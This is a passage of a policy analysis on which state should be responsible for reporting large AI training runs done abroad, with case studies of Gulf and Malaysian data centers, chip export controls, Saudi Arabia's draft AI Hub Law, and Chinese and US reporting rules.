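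The first phase is to go ahead on its original site with some added protection. Its progress is hard to judge from outside. Semafor reported in October 2025 that the first 200 megawatts were on schedule for 2026. Epoch AI's latest satellite image, from 16 November 2025, showed two partly built halls and no clear sign of others. From that image and the progress of a similar data center in Ajman, Epoch AI projected that both halls would be running by 1 December 2026. The image was taken before the war, so the projection is not based on direct evidence of how the fighting affected the schedule. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028.

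OpenAI has also pulled back elsewhere. The group behind Stargate stopped its British and Norwegian projects and decided not to expand its main Texas site, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026). OpenAI told Reuters in September that it was making "good progress" in the UAE.

Spreading the sites out would not change the answer under a territorial rule, since every location would still be in the UAE, but it would make the rule harder to apply. Inspectors would have more places to visit, and analysts who estimate capacity from satellite images would see much less of an underground hall. It might also push the later phases toward inference, since training works best on chips that sit close together. Distance is less of an obstacle than it was, because developers have started linking separate data centers to train one model, but those links are expensive.

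### Humain and its customers

Saudi Arabia's plans center on a company rather than a single campus. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, established Humain in May 2025 to carry out its AI ambitions. The oil company Aramco holds 49 percent, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a post on an investment site. The Saudi state controls both PIF and Aramco, so the exact split matters little in deciding which state Humain belongs to. Chief executive Tareq Amin wants to list Humain on stock exchanges in both Riyadh and New York by 2029, which could complicate that question.

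Humain wants to build 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. In early 2026, all data centers in Saudi Arabia, including those not used for AI, had a capacity of 467 megawatts, according to official figures quoted by Hancock. Humain's financing is a better guide to the near term. In November 2026, a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend it up to $293 million for chips, enough for about 25 megawatts, Nexithon Technologies reported. The fund also agreed to lend up to $373 million for grid connections that could eventually serve one gigawatt.

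Part of the capacity is already in use. Humain's cloud service runs on Blackwell chips, and the Saudi Ministry of Commerce is one of its first customers, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*. Humain plans to expand the service to about 35 megawatts by mid-2027.

*Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a larger plan to deploy about 27,000 chips and develop up to 84 megawatts, in phases starting at the end of the year. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that 50 megawatts, about 60 percent of the total, is for an unnamed US customer. A rule based on company nationality would still work, because the customer is known to be from the US, but the public information is not enough for anyone to contact the customer and ask what it is training.

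Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, signed a preliminary agreement the same month to take up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, the industrial city in Neom on the Red Sea coast. This made it the site's first customer, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt are building 100 of the planned 360 megawatts, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt* (2026). The Arab News article gives late 2027 as the expected start of phased operations, while MEA Tech Watch's *HUMAIN and DataVolt begin 100MW AI data centre development at NEOM's Oxagon* gives 2028 for the first 100 megawatts. Nebius rents computing to other companies, so the company training a model at Neom would be one of its customers and could come from a fourth country.

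Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, is to deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh, according to Tech Africa News (2025). If that happens, an American company would decide who uses those machines, even though they would be in Saudi Arabia. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that Humain is also seeking a contractor for its own 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh, with an option to double the capacity.

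Elon Musk's AI company xAI has the most ambitious project. In November 2025 Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain that would use Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Humain's release, *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*, described it as xAI's first large-scale deployment outside the United States and said xAI would help launch a first cluster of about 18,000 GB300s. A year later, Hancock still wrote about the 500-megawatt site in the future tense. Hancock's article is weak evidence about construction because it was about Nvidia, but Humain's cloud target of 35 megawatts by mid-2027 also suggests that a site fourteen times that size is some way off.

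Humain is trying to attract more foreign developers. Amin said that its planned venture fund, worth at least $10 billion, would invest only in companies that commit to doing part of their computing in Saudi data centers or to establishing a workforce in the country. An AI startup that took the money might therefore do some of its training in Saudi Arabia mainly to meet the fund's conditions, rather than to get chips or electricity.

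### The US conditions on Saudi chips

Saudi Arabia does not have the export status that the UAE gained in July 2026, so Humain still needs US approval for its advanced chips. Its November 2025 approval, for up to 35,000 GB300s, was conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was to monitor. G42's approval carried the same condition. The announcement did not specify the requirements, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged Washington to publish them.

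Publication would help settle how much the US government can already learn. If Humain has to report only where its chips are and who has physical access to them, the reports would do little to help anyone count training runs. If it also has to name its customers and describe their largest jobs, BIS may already be receiving much of the information an international register would need. Either way, other states would see the reports only if the US government chose to share them.

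Humain wants to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *HUMAIN Expands NVIDIA Partnership for AI Infrastructure*. That is about 17 times the number approved in 2025, although chips that Humain installs in the United States need no export license. Humain also has a $10 billion deal with AMD for 500 megawatts and a 200-megawatt deal with Qualcomm, according to Fortune (2025). These deals would not free it from US controls, because both suppliers are US companies.

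Some security experts worry about Humain because Saudi Arabia has defense technology agreements with China and Aramco has spoken openly about using models from DeepSeek. Mohammed Soliman, who follows the region's technology deals, told Hancock that outside investors are how Humain "gets ready for a G42-style arrangement with Washington". The departure of Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 may slow further deals. It gave US lawmakers new arguments for several chip-control bills, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts but announce fewer new ones and pay more attention to end-use checks.

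### Training or inference?

The US announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus suggests that it is meant mostly for inference. The Commerce Department wrote that US hyperscalers would be able to offer "latency-friendly services" to the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 kilometers. Latency is the delay between a request and the reply. A signal takes about 16 milliseconds to travel 3,200 kilometers through optical fiber, and more than 50 to get from Abu Dhabi to the east coast of the United States. A shorter delay helps people who are using a model but makes no difference to a training run, which has no users yet. Even for a chatbot the gain is small, since a model often needs several seconds to write an answer. The phrase is therefore better evidence of the planners' intentions than of any technical need to build there.

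Later statements fit this reading. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that the finished Stargate UAE could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Domestic demand alone could hardly use the site's full capacity. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to provide the equivalent of 2 million H100s, or one for every five or six of the UAE's about 11 million residents.

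The plans also include training. Humain said in its release that the xAI facility would support training future versions of Grok, xAI's model, and serve as an "inference outpost". In May 2025, Nvidia described Humain's planned data centers as a foundation for training and deploying "sovereign" models, or models that a country develops under its own control. Quantum Zeitgeist reported that Humain also intends to train its chatbot, Humain Chat, with Nvidia's open Nemotron technology.

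Both states already have their own models. In Abu Dhabi, the government's Technology Innovation Institute develops the Falcon models, and MBZUAI, a state-funded university, develops K2 (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). The Saudi data and AI authority started ALLaM, a family of Arabic and English models that Humain has since taken over. These models have been much smaller than the frontier models of their time, and some have relied heavily on foreign models or cloud services. MBZUAI built the first version of its K2 Think model on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in Amazon's cloud. That run took about 7 million chip-hours, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, so it would have fallen below a reporting threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

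If Humain trains the next ALLaM in Riyadh on its own chips, all three rules assign the run to Saudi Arabia. A Gulf developer's run can be harder to assign, as with Falcon 180B, because Amazon owned the chips and may have kept them in another country. At the Gulf campuses, the disputed cases would come from foreign tenants. US developers have less need than Chinese ones to train abroad, because they can buy the best chips at home and already have clusters there as large as anything in the Gulf. Most of the Gulf capacity that opens in the next year or two will therefore probably run finished models, with xAI the most likely exception if its site gets built.

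However, a site's main purpose is a poor guide to which pledges it could trigger. On the assumptions used for the hypothetical run, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over a day, and 18,000 GB300s could do so in under a week. OpenAI could run ChatGPT from Abu Dhabi for 50 weeks of the year and complete a reportable training run in the other two. A pledge that exempted "inference data centers" would miss that run, so the duty to report would have to apply to the computing job rather than the site.

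### The parties to each campus

The table lists the parties as companies announced them or reporters described them. Several of the Saudi arrangements are still plans.

| Site | Party | Part | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42, with its subsidiary Khazna | Builds the site and probably owns the chips | UAE |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI | Operator and main user | United States |
| Stargate UAE | Oracle | Operator, and possibly owner of some chips | United States |
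| Stargate UAE | Nvidia and Cisco | Suppliers of chips and networking | United States |
| Stargate UAE | SoftBank | Partner | Japan |
| Humain's sites | Humain (PIF and, reportedly, Aramco) | Developer and cloud provider | Saudi Arabia |
| Humain's sites | Unnamed customer | User of 50 megawatts | United States |
| Neom | DataVolt | Developer, with Humain | Saudi Arabia |
| Neom | Nebius | First customer, for up to 50 megawatts | Netherlands |
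| Riyadh "AI Zone" | AWS | To deploy and manage up to 150,000 chips | United States |
| Planned 500-megawatt site | xAI | Co-developer and user | United States |

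## What would a territorial rule ask of the host state?

Under a territorial rule, Malaysia would be responsible for the Chinese developer's hypothetical training run. To keep a promise to report such runs, the Malaysian government would need to know that one was under way, how large it was and who had ordered it. It has the authority to demand that information, but its current rules do not require anyone to provide it. The main rules in Thailand, Singapore, the UAE and Saudi Arabia do not seem to require it either.

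### Authority on the host's own soil

A data center is hard to hide and slow to move. It needs a building permit and a grid connection, and the host state usually controls both. The host can attach conditions before construction starts, send inspectors afterwards, and cut the power if an operator refuses to cooperate. Under a territorial rule, a developer also gains nothing by changing its paperwork, for example by replacing a Singaporean subsidiary with a Malaysian one, as the unnamed developer in Malaysia did.

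International law gives the host a strong position. The arbitrator Max Huber, in the Island of Palmas case of 1928, described territorial sovereignty as the exclusive right to act as a state in a place, along with a duty to protect other states' rights there. The Permanent Court of International Justice had held in the Lotus case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. China can make laws for Chinese companies abroad, but its inspectors could not enter a data center in Johor unless Malaysia agreed.

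In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters, because it must have known about them, but added that control over a territory does not by itself prove that a state knew of every unlawful act there. A host state that had pledged to report training runs could hardly rely on that point, since it would have promised to find out about them.

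Malaysia showed in November 2026 that a host state can act quickly against data center tenants, but it was working from an American list. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six related firms over the suspected diversion of chips. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) then had the country's investment agency tell data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Twelve days earlier the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had said he could not see which law would let him investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, if it had bought chips for its own use in data centers (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

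### What the host can see

Several kinds of evidence are available to a host without the help of whoever is using the chips.

| Evidence | What the host learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Where the site is and roughly how large | Which chips are inside, until an inspector goes in |
| Electricity use | Roughly how many chips are running, if the type is known | How many customers share them, and for what |
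| Chip imports | How many chips enter the country | Who rents them once they are installed |
| Leases | Which companies occupy the building | The tenants' own customers |
| Network traffic | How much data enters and leaves | The content, if the customer encrypts it |

Electricity use is probably the most useful clue to whether a site has hosted a large training run. On the earlier assumptions, 10²⁵ operations on H100s take about 10 gigawatt-hours, or 4 if the chips somehow ran at peak speed throughout. A host could therefore rule out a run of that size at any H100 site that had used less than 4 gigawatt-hours. With Blackwell chips, the threshold is nearer 2. Few commercial sites could be ruled out this way for long, since even a 4-megawatt hall uses 4 gigawatt-hours in six weeks.

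Above that level, a meter cannot distinguish one customer's run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations from twenty customers' jobs of 10²⁴ each. The pattern of power use over time gives some hints. Training tends to keep chips busy day and night, with sharp swings in power when they all pause to exchange results, while demand from chatbot users rises and falls over the day. But some inference also runs around the clock in large batches, and an operator can smooth out the swings.

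Malaysia plans to use power consumption to catch chip smugglers, presumably by looking for sites that draw too little power for the chips they declared. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* pointed out that chips' real power use varies and that a lack of physical audits could undermine the scheme. Electricity contracts are a worse guide than metered use. Johari put the maximum demand of the country's 117 data centers at about 23.5 gigawatts, while Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, gave the industry's capacity as 1.4 gigawatts. Part of the difference may arise because operators sign up for power years before they need it. A source who had managed a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that they do this to lock in the price.

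A lease can also omit the company that uses the chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. In such an arrangement, the lease would name Speedmatrix, and an official would have to see Speedmatrix's own contracts to find Alibaba.

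Teoh reported that Malaysian regulations do not require data centers to disclose their end users. But Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some know-your-customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. The American company may therefore know more about the users of Malaysian data centers than the Malaysian government does.

A cloud provider that rents out whole servers knows how many chips a customer has and for how long, but it may not know whether the customer is training a model. The host state could still use the rental records for a rough check. Performing 10²⁵ operations takes at least 2.8 million hours of H100 time, so the host could require providers to report any customer that rented more than this in a year, without anyone inspecting the customer's code. The requirement would also cover a good deal of inference, and a developer could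 stay under the limit by renting through several companies. To learn the actual number of operations and what the model is meant to do, the host would need the developer's cooperation.

### Malaysia's permits and planned laws

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia's main rule on AI chips has controlled the export, transshipment and transit of advanced chips under the Strategic Trade Act, a law aimed mainly at weapons of mass destruction. The control was in force in July 2026, when Malaysia notified it to the World Trade Organization (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026).

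Malaysia's announcement of its AI chip rule and the rule's legal text differ in scope. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) describes a permit requirement for all such movements of US chips. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) requires exporters to notify the ministry 30 days ahead if they know or suspect that the chips will support weapons of mass destruction. The directive also applies regardless of where the chips come from, as the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* noted. Its main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, and an H100 scores about 16,000.

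On either reading, the rule does not cover a developer that rents H100s in Johor, trains a model and leaves the chips where they are. Malaysia does not require a license to import AI chips either. Johari said on 12 November that the government was considering a law to monitor data center operations, including their use of high-performance chips. Anyone planning a data center would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of chips coming in. These disclosures would help a government find large training runs, but they would not show what the chips were used for.

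Twelve days later he narrowed the plan. Operators will not have to declare chips that fall outside US export controls, according to The Star's *Johari* (2026). What Malaysia knows about the computing on its own soil would then depend on which chips the United States controls. If the United States stopped controlling a chip, that chip might drop off the Malaysian register.

The planned AI Governance Bill, on which the National AI Office consulted in July 2026, comes closer to covering training. It would apply to AI systems "designed, developed, or used in Malaysia", and its definition of a developer includes whoever trains the model, according to a summary by Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026). On a natural reading, a Chinese company training a model in Johor would be a developer under the bill.

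However, an offshore training run might fall outside Malaysia's bill in several ways. The bill regulates an "AI system", defined as the operative system through which AI works in practice, and a file of parameters that leaves the country before anyone uses it may not be one. It is also unclear whether a model is "developed in Malaysia" when its engineers are in Beijing and only the chips are in Johor. The data center operator, the company Malaysia could reach most easily, probably counts as neither a developer nor a deployer, since it does not shape the model or decide how to use it.

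The planned duties would also depend on the risk of harm rather than the size of the training run. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026), systems that create a risk of harms such as death, injury or a breach of the law would need risk assessments, documentation and human oversight. The law firms' summaries mention no threshold in computing operations. Developers would have to report incidents and near misses, but this duty would not cover a large run that went smoothly.

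Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo expected to table the bill by the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). The government is also setting up an AI safety institute to test systems and develop standards, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). Malaysia still has time to add a duty to report large training runs to the bill, and the institute would be an obvious recipient of the reports.

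### Rules in the other host states

Singapore could make reporting a condition of approving new data centers. It has strong leverage because space and power for them are scarce, and since a pause on approvals between 2019 and 2022 it has chosen which projects may have capacity. Its export controls apply to goods that leave or pass through the country. The fraud charges that prosecutors brought against three men in 2025 concerned false statements they allegedly made to suppliers about who would use certain servers. The 2024 amendments to the Cybersecurity Act cover large cloud and data center providers, but they concern security incidents. The government has relied mostly on voluntary frameworks for AI itself.

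Thailand can control exports of sensitive goods under a 2019 law on weapons of mass destruction. Its Board of Investment gives data centers tax breaks and could make reporting a condition of receiving them. In 2025, Thai officials consulted on principles for an AI law that would base obligations on risk.

The UAE has federal laws on sensitive goods and on personal data, but the most specific limits on its Abu Dhabi campus are the US terms on who may receive and use the chips.

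Saudi regulators have issued several AI policies since the government named 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence". DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists a Responsible AI Policy, a national risk management framework, and drafts on cybersecurity and personal data. Judging by their titles, these documents are mostly about how organizations adopt AI and handle data.

None of the rules described here requires a company to tell the host state that it is training a large model. Each of the five states could probably start collecting these reports through permits, power contracts or tax breaks, without waiting for a general AI law.

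### Gaps in a territorial pledge

The most obvious gap in a territorial rule is that a developer can move its next training run to a host state that has made no commitments. A data center takes a year or more to build, but a customer can move to another one much faster.

A pledge can also be too vague to check. If a host promised to supervise "high-risk" training without setting a threshold, it could decide that no run on its soil had ever qualified. The European Union's AI Act avoids part of this problem by presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. But a developer could stay under such a threshold in each country by splitting a run across a border. If it divided a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations evenly between linked data centers in Johor and Singapore, Malaysia and Singapore would each host 0.8 × 10²⁵, and neither would have to report.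 Each host would have to pledge to count the whole run, whose size it could learn only from the developer or the other host.

The host loses most of its influence over the developer once the finished model leaves and the lease ends. If providers reported every three months, a 60-day run could end before the host learned of it. Advance notice would help, and Malaysia's chip directive already uses a 30-day notice period for exports. But a host that had also promised to have models tested before release would depend on the home state, because the developer could finish the model and release it from there. A territorial pledge therefore suits reporting, and perhaps orders to pause a run, better than it suits testing.

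The host state may also prefer not to investigate. Mustaffa reported that data centers and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (S$38.9 billion), or 35.2 percent, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, up from 0.4 percent in 2021. The United States was the largest foreign investor overall, followed by China and Singapore, so a strict Malaysian supervisor would be questioning companies from the countries that invest most. Industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's data center capacity serves the Chinese market.

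Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions. DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, expects the kingdom to become one of the largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026). Nanda has an interest in saying so, but a government that shared his ambition would hesitate to impose an obligation that rival hosts did not.

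Not checking on tenants can also cost Malaysia investment. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled in November while lenders waited for Washington's new rules. One said that no lender would deal with a company once the United States had opened a probe into it. Johari similarly said that the US rules would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Because lenders are worried about export controls, Malaysia has a good reason to learn who its tenants are but much less reason to ask what they are training.

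### Data embassies and the Saudi hub law

Some states have gone further and offered to let foreign law apply inside data centers in their territory. The law firm Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines a data embassy as a data center located in one country but under the legal jurisdiction and control of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017 so that Estonia could keep copies of important government databases abroad. Bahrain, which signed the Paris Call, extended the idea beyond governments with a 2018 decree that applies the law of a foreign cloud customer's home country to the data it stores in Bahrain.

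Saudi Arabia proposed a broader version on 14 April 2025, when its Communications, Space and Technology Commission published a draft Global AI Hub Law, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The draft describes three kinds of hub:

- A Private Hub, which a foreign "Guest Country" alone operates, as DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) explains.
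- An Extended Hub, which a third-party operator runs under shared oversight.
- A Virtual Hub, in which an approved provider hosts foreign AI systems under the jurisdiction of the customer's home country. This and the previous description come from TransPerfect Legal's *Saudi Arabia’s Global AI Hub Law*, a vendor's blog post.

One motive for the law was access to AI chips. Computer Weekly reported in May 2025 that analysts and industry insiders expected it to help Saudi Arabia obtain chips that the United States then restricted. That motive has weakened since the United States began approving sales directly to Humain.

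The draft does not appear to have become law. The consultation closed in May 2025, and in December 2025 Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* reported that the government had not published a final text, which would take effect 60 days after publication. Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox*, a June 2026 blog post and so fairly weak evidence, still described the draft as under review.

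Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law could badly weaken a territorial pledge if it passed. Suppose Saudi Arabia had promised to report every training run above 10²⁵ operations, and a Chinese developer trained a larger model in a Virtual Hub in Riyadh. The run would count toward the Saudi pledge because the chips were on Saudi soil, but Chinese law would govern the system, and Saudi officials might have no right to demand the records needed to report the run. Saudi Arabia could instead interpret its pledge as covering only data centers under Saudi law. For Virtual Hubs, that would in effect turn the territorial rule into a company-nationality rule, even though no negotiator had chosen one. The run would then be China's to report, and if China had made no pledge, nobody would have to report it.

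Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a host state's officials may not enter a foreign embassy without the ambassador's consent, even though the embassy stands on the host's territory. If a Private Hub had the same protection, a territorial rule would make Saudi Arabia responsible for a training run that it could not inspect.

I think this problem is easier to fix than most of the others, because the host grants the special status and can set its terms. Saudi Arabia could make reporting of large runs a condition of each hub agreement. Reporting chip-hours would disclose nothing about a customer's files, so it need not conflict with foreign law over the data. An international text could also require a host to report even where it lets foreign law apply. Governments could agree on such a clause much more easily before they sign the hub agreements than afterwards.

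### A responsible state for every run

Defenders of the territorial rule can reply that it almost always identifies a responsible state. Every chip has a physical location, whereas a developer can hide its nationality behind an offshore holding company, and a fund with investors in several countries may own the chips. The rule can also cover most unusual locations, because international law assigns a ship on the high seas to its flag state and a satellite to the state that registered it. National greenhouse gas inventories follow a similar rule, mostly counting emissions in the country where they occur.

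The reply is correct but incomplete, because the state responsible for a training run may have made no commitment and may be unable to detect the run. A territorial rule does make a missing commitment easy to spot. If Thailand had large clusters and no commitment, other governments would know that runs there were going unreported and which government to press, even if they didn't know who the developers were.

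## What would a company-nationality rule ask of China and the United States?

Under a company-nationality rule, a state's pledge would cover its companies wherever they train, so a developer could not escape it by renting chips in a different host state. China would have to report the hypothetical run in Malaysia, and the United States would have to report a run by OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. Both governments have considerable power over their developers, but neither has a law that plainly requires a company to tell its home government about a training run abroad. A company's nationality can also be hard to determine, because lawyers use several tests that sometimes give different answers.

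### Incorporation, headquarters and control

The traditional test of a company's nationality is its place of incorporation. The International Court of Justice applied it in 1970 in the Barcelona Traction case, which concerned a company that was incorporated in Toronto and supplied electricity in Catalonia. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who it said owned most of the shares. The Court rejected the claim, holding that the right to protect a company normally belongs to the state under whose laws it was formed and where it has its registered office, in this case Canada.

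The judgment concerns which state may bring a claim for a company that another state has harmed. It does not settle which state must supervise the company, and governments can choose another test in a treaty. In 2006 the UN's International Law Commission proposed an exception to the place-of-incorporation test. If foreigners control a company, it does no substantial business where it was incorporated, and its management and financial control are both in one other state, that other state would count as its home.

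The result of a headquarters test depends on where a company's managers work. Paperwork alone does not change it, but moving the headquarters can. Butterfly Effect, the startup behind the AI agent Manus, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025.

A control test follows the chain of ownership up to the ultimate parent. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 combines this test with the previous one by covering customers that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent headquartered there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

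| Company | Incorporation | Headquarters | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Cayman Islands (offshore company, which Moonshot is dissolving) and China (operating business) | China | Probably China |
| Kuala Lumpur company of the unnamed Chinese developer | Malaysia | Malaysia on paper, China in practice | Probably China, through an offshore holding company |
| G42 | UAE | UAE | UAE, or the United States after a majority sale |
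| Nebius | Netherlands | Netherlands | Unclear |

Moonshot's offshore company is registered in the Cayman Islands, and its operating assets are in mainland China, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*. This is a variable interest entity (VIE) structure, in which an offshore company controls a Chinese business through contracts. Caixin Global (2026) explained that the arrangement gets around China's limits on foreign investment in sectors such as the internet. The Cayman Islands are a British territory, and the United Kingdom conducts their foreign relations. If the UK made a pledge on training runs and extended it to the islands, a test based on where the top company was formed could make the UK responsible for a laboratory in Beijing.

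That odd result is about to disappear. In May 2026 Moonshot told its investors that it would start dismantling the structure to meet Beijing's requirements for a Hong Kong listing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Seyfferth's *Moonshot AI löst vor dem Börsengang die Cayman-Holding auf* ("Moonshot AI is dissolving its Cayman holding before its IPO", 2026) suggests that the work was still under way in November. Once the structure is gone, an incorporation test would assign Moonshot to China, although its engineers would still work in the same offices.

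A control test could be awkward to apply to Moonshot too. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital, HSG, Meituan and China Mobile among its investors. With so many owners, Moonshot may have no majority shareholder. The search for a parent would then end at Moonshot itself, and somebody would still have to decide its nationality.

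G42 is currently Emirati by control, incorporation and headquarters. It has reportedly discussed selling a majority stake to US companies, which could make it American by control but leave it Emirati by the other two tests. If a pledge assigned companies to states by control, G42's training runs would then fall under the United States' commitments instead of the UAE's, even if the same people kept training the same models in Abu Dhabi.

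Nebius is a Dutch company headquartered in Amsterdam. It was the parent of the Russian search company Yandex until it sold its Russian businesses in 2024. Its founder, Arkady Volozh, lives in Israel and holds shares with extra votes, so a control test might depend on his share of the votes and his citizenship. This would rarely matter at Neom, because the nationality rule applies to Nebius's customers rather than to Nebius itself.

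A rule based on the ultimate parent's headquarters gives sensible results in all four cases today, assigning Moonshot and the Kuala Lumpur company to China, G42 to the UAE and Nebius to the Netherlands. It would still need a fallback for companies without a clear parent and a way to handle companies that move during a training run.

### Looking through subsidiaries

US export controls include a detailed method for tracing ownership, the Affiliates Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 30 September 2025. Previously, a company on the Entity List could set up an unlisted subsidiary to buy on its behalf. The rule automatically extends the restrictions to any entity at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities (Bureau of Industry and Security 2025). BIS modeled it on the Treasury's long-standing rule for financial sanctions, according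 to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025).

If two listed companies own 30 and 20 percent of a Malaysian cloud company, their shares add up to 50 percent and the rule covers it. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a Singaporean firm, which owns half of a Malaysian one, the rule covers both, even though the listed company's economic share of the Malaysian firm is only 25 percent. Someone applying the same method to a training pledge could trace the Kuala Lumpur company through its offshore parent to the developer, if ownership records were available.

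A VIE structure is harder for such a method to handle. Suppose BIS listed a Beijing operating company, and the Cayman company controlling it by contract also owned a subsidiary in Singapore. The Beijing company would own no shares in that subsidiary, so a test based only on shares would miss the connection. A pledge would have to count control by contract as well as ownership.

The Affiliates Rule is not in force. The United States suspended it for all countries on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, and in November 2026 extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the US-China truce. If a pledge borrowed its definition of a subsidiary from US export law, that definition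 could change whenever Washington and Beijing made a new deal, so negotiators would do better to write the definition into the pledge.

### Chinese law on training abroad

China's main rules on generative AI, the interim measures that took effect in August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude organizations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. They would therefore not apply to a Chinese company that trained a model in Johor and sold it only to foreign customers.

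The measures do affect companies that "train abroad, run at home". A provider must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis for using personal information. These duties apply to the service in China, and the measures do not exempt models trained in foreign data centers. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Chinese regulators can therefore learn much about a model before or around its launch, but the measures set no threshold in computing operations and do not require anyone to report a training run.

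The Cybersecurity Law is no broader in this respect, since it governs the construction, operation and use of networks inside China. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI. It promises state support for research and computing infrastructure and calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision, but gives developers no specific duty concerning training. The amendments also widened the government's power to pursue foreigners who endanger China's cybersecurity from abroad, but that provision is not aimed at a Chinese laboratory renting servers in Malaysia.

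Other Chinese laws may give the government indirect knowledge of offshore training. Companies must register many foreign investments or get approval for them, which could alert officials to a new Malaysian subsidiary. Laws on data exports may also require a security assessment when important data, or the personal information of many people, leaves the country. The engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia might have needed one, depending on what was in the files. But these rules cover money and data leaving China, so even if officials enforced them perfectly, they might not learn how many operations a company had performed in Johor.

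### US law on training abroad

In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a reporting rule based on nationality, under which "covered U.S. persons" would report quarterly on any training run above 10²⁶ operations. The definition included companies formed under US law and their foreign branches, so it would have covered OpenAI's own work in Abu Dhabi. It might not have covered a subsidiary formed under Emirati law, which is a separate company rather than a branch. BIS never finalized the proposal, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

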